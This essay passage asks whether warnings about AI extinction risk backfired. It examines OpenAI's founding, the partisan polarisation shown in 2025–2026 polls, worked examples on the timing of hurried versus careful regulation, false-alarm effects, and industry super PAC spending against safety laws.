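The evidence about OpenAI comes from its founders. In 2014 Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, a book on the danger by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and said AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, had been "critical in the decision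 to start openai".

Altman may have enjoyed teasing a critic, but he had given much the same reason in a private email eight years earlier. It is harder to say whether OpenAI sped up AI progress. Google had already bought DeepMind, and in 2017 Google researchers working on translation invented the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots. Another company would probably have released something like ChatGPT within a few years. Those years could still have been valuable to people who think the world needs more time.

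*Pessimization is just ordinary failure*, a reply to Ngo, argues that ordinary mistakes explain most of these cases and that the new word adds little. Ngo has accepted that the idea could be used to demoralise people. The reply is a fair criticism of the general theory, since people remember ironic failures and forget campaigns that achieved nothing, but the evidence about OpenAI doesn't depend on that theory.

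Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie answers that campaigners now have clear requests to make, so alarm no longer has to lead to new laboratories. This deals with only part of the problem, because a government can believe the warning and still ignore the request. Goddard quotes POLITICO's finding that Americans were split on whether to slow down if it meant falling behind other countries (*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 2026). President Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

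There is little sign, however, that warnings created Trump's enthusiasm for the race. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes him as having favoured fast development from the start. Other governments have reacted differently to the same alarm. The European Union called for limits in the same week that Trump dismissed fears of extinction, according to *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026). Few investors took human-level AI seriously in 2015, but today's investors already know that AI might be important, so warnings probably attract fewer new competitors than they did then.

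### Splitting along party lines

In 2023 conservatives were 3 points more likely than liberals to worry about AI ending humanity, but by September 2026 liberals were 17 points more likely to worry. YouGov had published those figures by 15 September, a day after Trump called the fears a hoax, so most of the gap had probably opened before his remark.

Other polls don't show a sudden break in September either. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) cites a Pew survey from June 2025 that found the parties equally worried, after several years in which Republicans had been more worried. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also found them level in July 2026 on whether AI was risky for society. But YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* had already found a gap between the parties on whether some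 technology would end the human race. The first poll after Trump's posts was *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters that began the next day. AP-NORC's survey, reported by Ortutay and Sanders, ended two weeks after the posts.

| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% |
| YouGov, before September 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
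| University of Wisconsin–Madison, July 2026 | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% |
| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September 2026 | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% |

None of these polls asked the same question just before and just after Trump's remarks, so they can't measure the effect of those remarks. Question wording may explain much of the variation. Nearly everyone will agree that AI is "somewhat" risky, which leaves little room for a gap, while Trump and the AI companies were arguing about the speed of development.

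The parties were also moving apart on AI in general well before September. Axios (2026) reported in May that 44% of Republicans had become more positive about AI over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats, and suggested that Trump's support for AI might be reassuring his party. The Washington Times (2026), writing about the same poll, noted that the two parties had viewed AI companies about equally in 2024. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 53% of Republicans viewed AI favourably, while 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavourably. Because the split is over AI as a whole, extinction warnings can't be its main cause.

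But the warnings gave Trump something to attack. Basu reports that he grouped AI fears with climate change and the Russia investigation as "hoaxes" and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. David Sacks, his AI adviser, had already described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials.

Republican voters have not simply followed Trump on AI. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of how he was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% weren't sure. Many of them could still be persuaded by either side.

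Opinion on AI risk could divide along party lines, as opinion on climate change did. In 1997 about half of each party told Gallup that global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats and about four in ten Republicans said so, a gap of roughly 34 points after 11 years, or 3 points a year. On AI and extinction, the difference between liberals and conservatives has moved by 20 points in a little over three years, or about 6 points a year. Liberals and conservatives usually disagree more than Democrats and Republicans do, so the true difference in speed is probably smaller. In both cases, most of the change came from one side becoming more worried.

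The division over climate made laws harder to pass and easier to undo. In 2008, both presidential candidates promised to cap emissions, but only eight House Republicans voted for the cap the following year. No Republican in either house voted for the 2022 climate law, and in 2025 a Republican Congress cut many of its tax credits.

Part of the problem was who delivered the message. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found that Republican scepticism about climate change grew partly in reaction to what Democratic politicians said in the news. A campaign that relies on Bernie Sanders to explain superintelligence risks the same reaction. Ségerie replies that AI policy is already partisan. But most voters in both parties still want AI under human control, and campaigners could lose much of that agreement.

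### Fixing the wrong rules in place

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan in 2025, takes superintelligence fairly seriously but fears a rush to legislate. He thinks light regulation is safer because governments are incompetent and self-interested, and bad rules are hard to remove. Ségerie answers that if the chance of an AI takeover is about 50%, doing nothing is far more dangerous than passing a clumsy law.

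Much depends on how soon the danger comes. In an invented example, the total chance of catastrophe is 20%. A hurried law passed today would remove a tenth of the danger still to come. A careful law passed in five years would remove a fifth of it, but passing the first law rules out the second. If 2 of the 20 percentage points fall within the next five years, the laws would reduce the risk by:

Hurried law: 0.10 × 20 = 2 points

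Careful law: 0.20 × (20 − 2) = 3.6 points

It is better to wait. But if 12 of the 20 points fall within those five years, the careful law comes too late for most of the danger:

Careful law: 0.20 × (20 − 12) = 1.6 points

Hurrying is now better, and the two laws would do equally well if half of the danger fell within the five years. Doubling the total risk would double every result, so it wouldn't change which law is better. Ségerie's coin-flip argument is therefore a good reason to accept the drawbacks of regulation, but it is a reason to hurry only if the danger is also near.

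The example also assumes that the first law blocks the second. Sometimes this is nearly true. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act in 2001 but did not end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records under it until 2015. AI policy has been easier to reverse so far. For example, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. California's SB 53 also requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year.

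California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, gives some support to Ball's concern about outdated rules. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Three months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones on many tests, and said the final training run cost under $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research, but the model would still have been far below the bill's threshold.

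The state laws that passed mostly require transparency, so a mistake in them would be fairly easy to correct. Congress has not passed a national ban or licensing system, where a mistake could be much harder to correct.

### Crying wolf

In mid-2023 a researcher who shared campaigners' fears warned that their publicity might have succeeded too early. The researcher thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away. The worry was that by 2028, just as the world was entering the most dangerous period, people might remember the alarm of 2023 as silly, and politicians who had spoken up would be embarrassed. The researcher advised campaigners to say plainly that the danger might take decades to arrive, and to stay on good terms with people who work on AI's present harms.

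For a while, events seemed to support this. Public concern about extinction fell by ten points between April 2023 and late 2024. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said at a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. But public concern had recovered by spring 2026.

One person who replied to the researcher in 2023 had expected this. They argued that if dangerous AI were still decades away, AI would keep doing impressive things in the meantime, so few people would think the warnings had been foolish. The researcher called this a strong counter-argument, and so far it has been the better prediction. Fast progress has also weakened some critics' arguments. A reader of *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, an essay attacking the movement, objected that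 it treated human-level AI as too distant to worry about, a position that is much harder to defend at the end of 2026.

The danger has not gone away, because some of the newer warnings come with dates, such as Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the true chance is 10% and that it is zero. If ten years pass safely, the listener should then believe the warning with a probability of:

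(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.47, or 47%

A decade without a catastrophe should hardly change the listener's mind, but people sometimes discount warnings after false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms. Extinction is a very different kind of danger, and no one has tested whether people respond to warnings about AI in the same way.

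Warnings can also lose credibility because of who gives them. In the September Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, several of whom had just called for a slowdown. Ségerie says that when he told ministers' staff about a powerful new Anthropic model, they asked whether it was just hype.

### Provoking the industry

AI companies and their investors have spent heavily to fight regulation, and some of that spending was in direct response to extinction warnings. In 2024 POLITICO reported that technology companies and venture capitalists were spending millions of dollars to persuade Washington that fears of an AI apocalypse were overblown.

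Leading the Future, the largest of the industry's political groups, started in August 2025 with pledges of more than $100 million, the month after the Senate refused to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. The group first targeted Alex Bores and cited his RAISE Act as a reason. The timing and the target suggest that its backers were responding to laws that safety groups had promoted.

But they would probably have spent a lot even without any talk of extinction. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, mostly about issues like deepfakes and hiring. The cryptocurrency industry had also shown in 2024 that a well-funded super PAC could frighten politicians, and one of its advisers later helped lead the AI group. Meta set up its own super PACs for state elections around the same time.

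The money may have had some effect before the midterms. In September, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI* that neither party was willing to take advantage of the public's distrust of AI companies. But safety groups eventually outspent the industry, whose candidates did badly.

Opposition of this kind leaves the public less safe than silence would have only if it removes protections that would have existed without the campaigning. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, which Sacks championed, comes closest to doing this because it could weaken rules on deepfakes and hiring as well as rules on catastrophic risk. But without safety campaigners, California and New York might have had no catastrophic-risk laws for the Justice Department to challenge.
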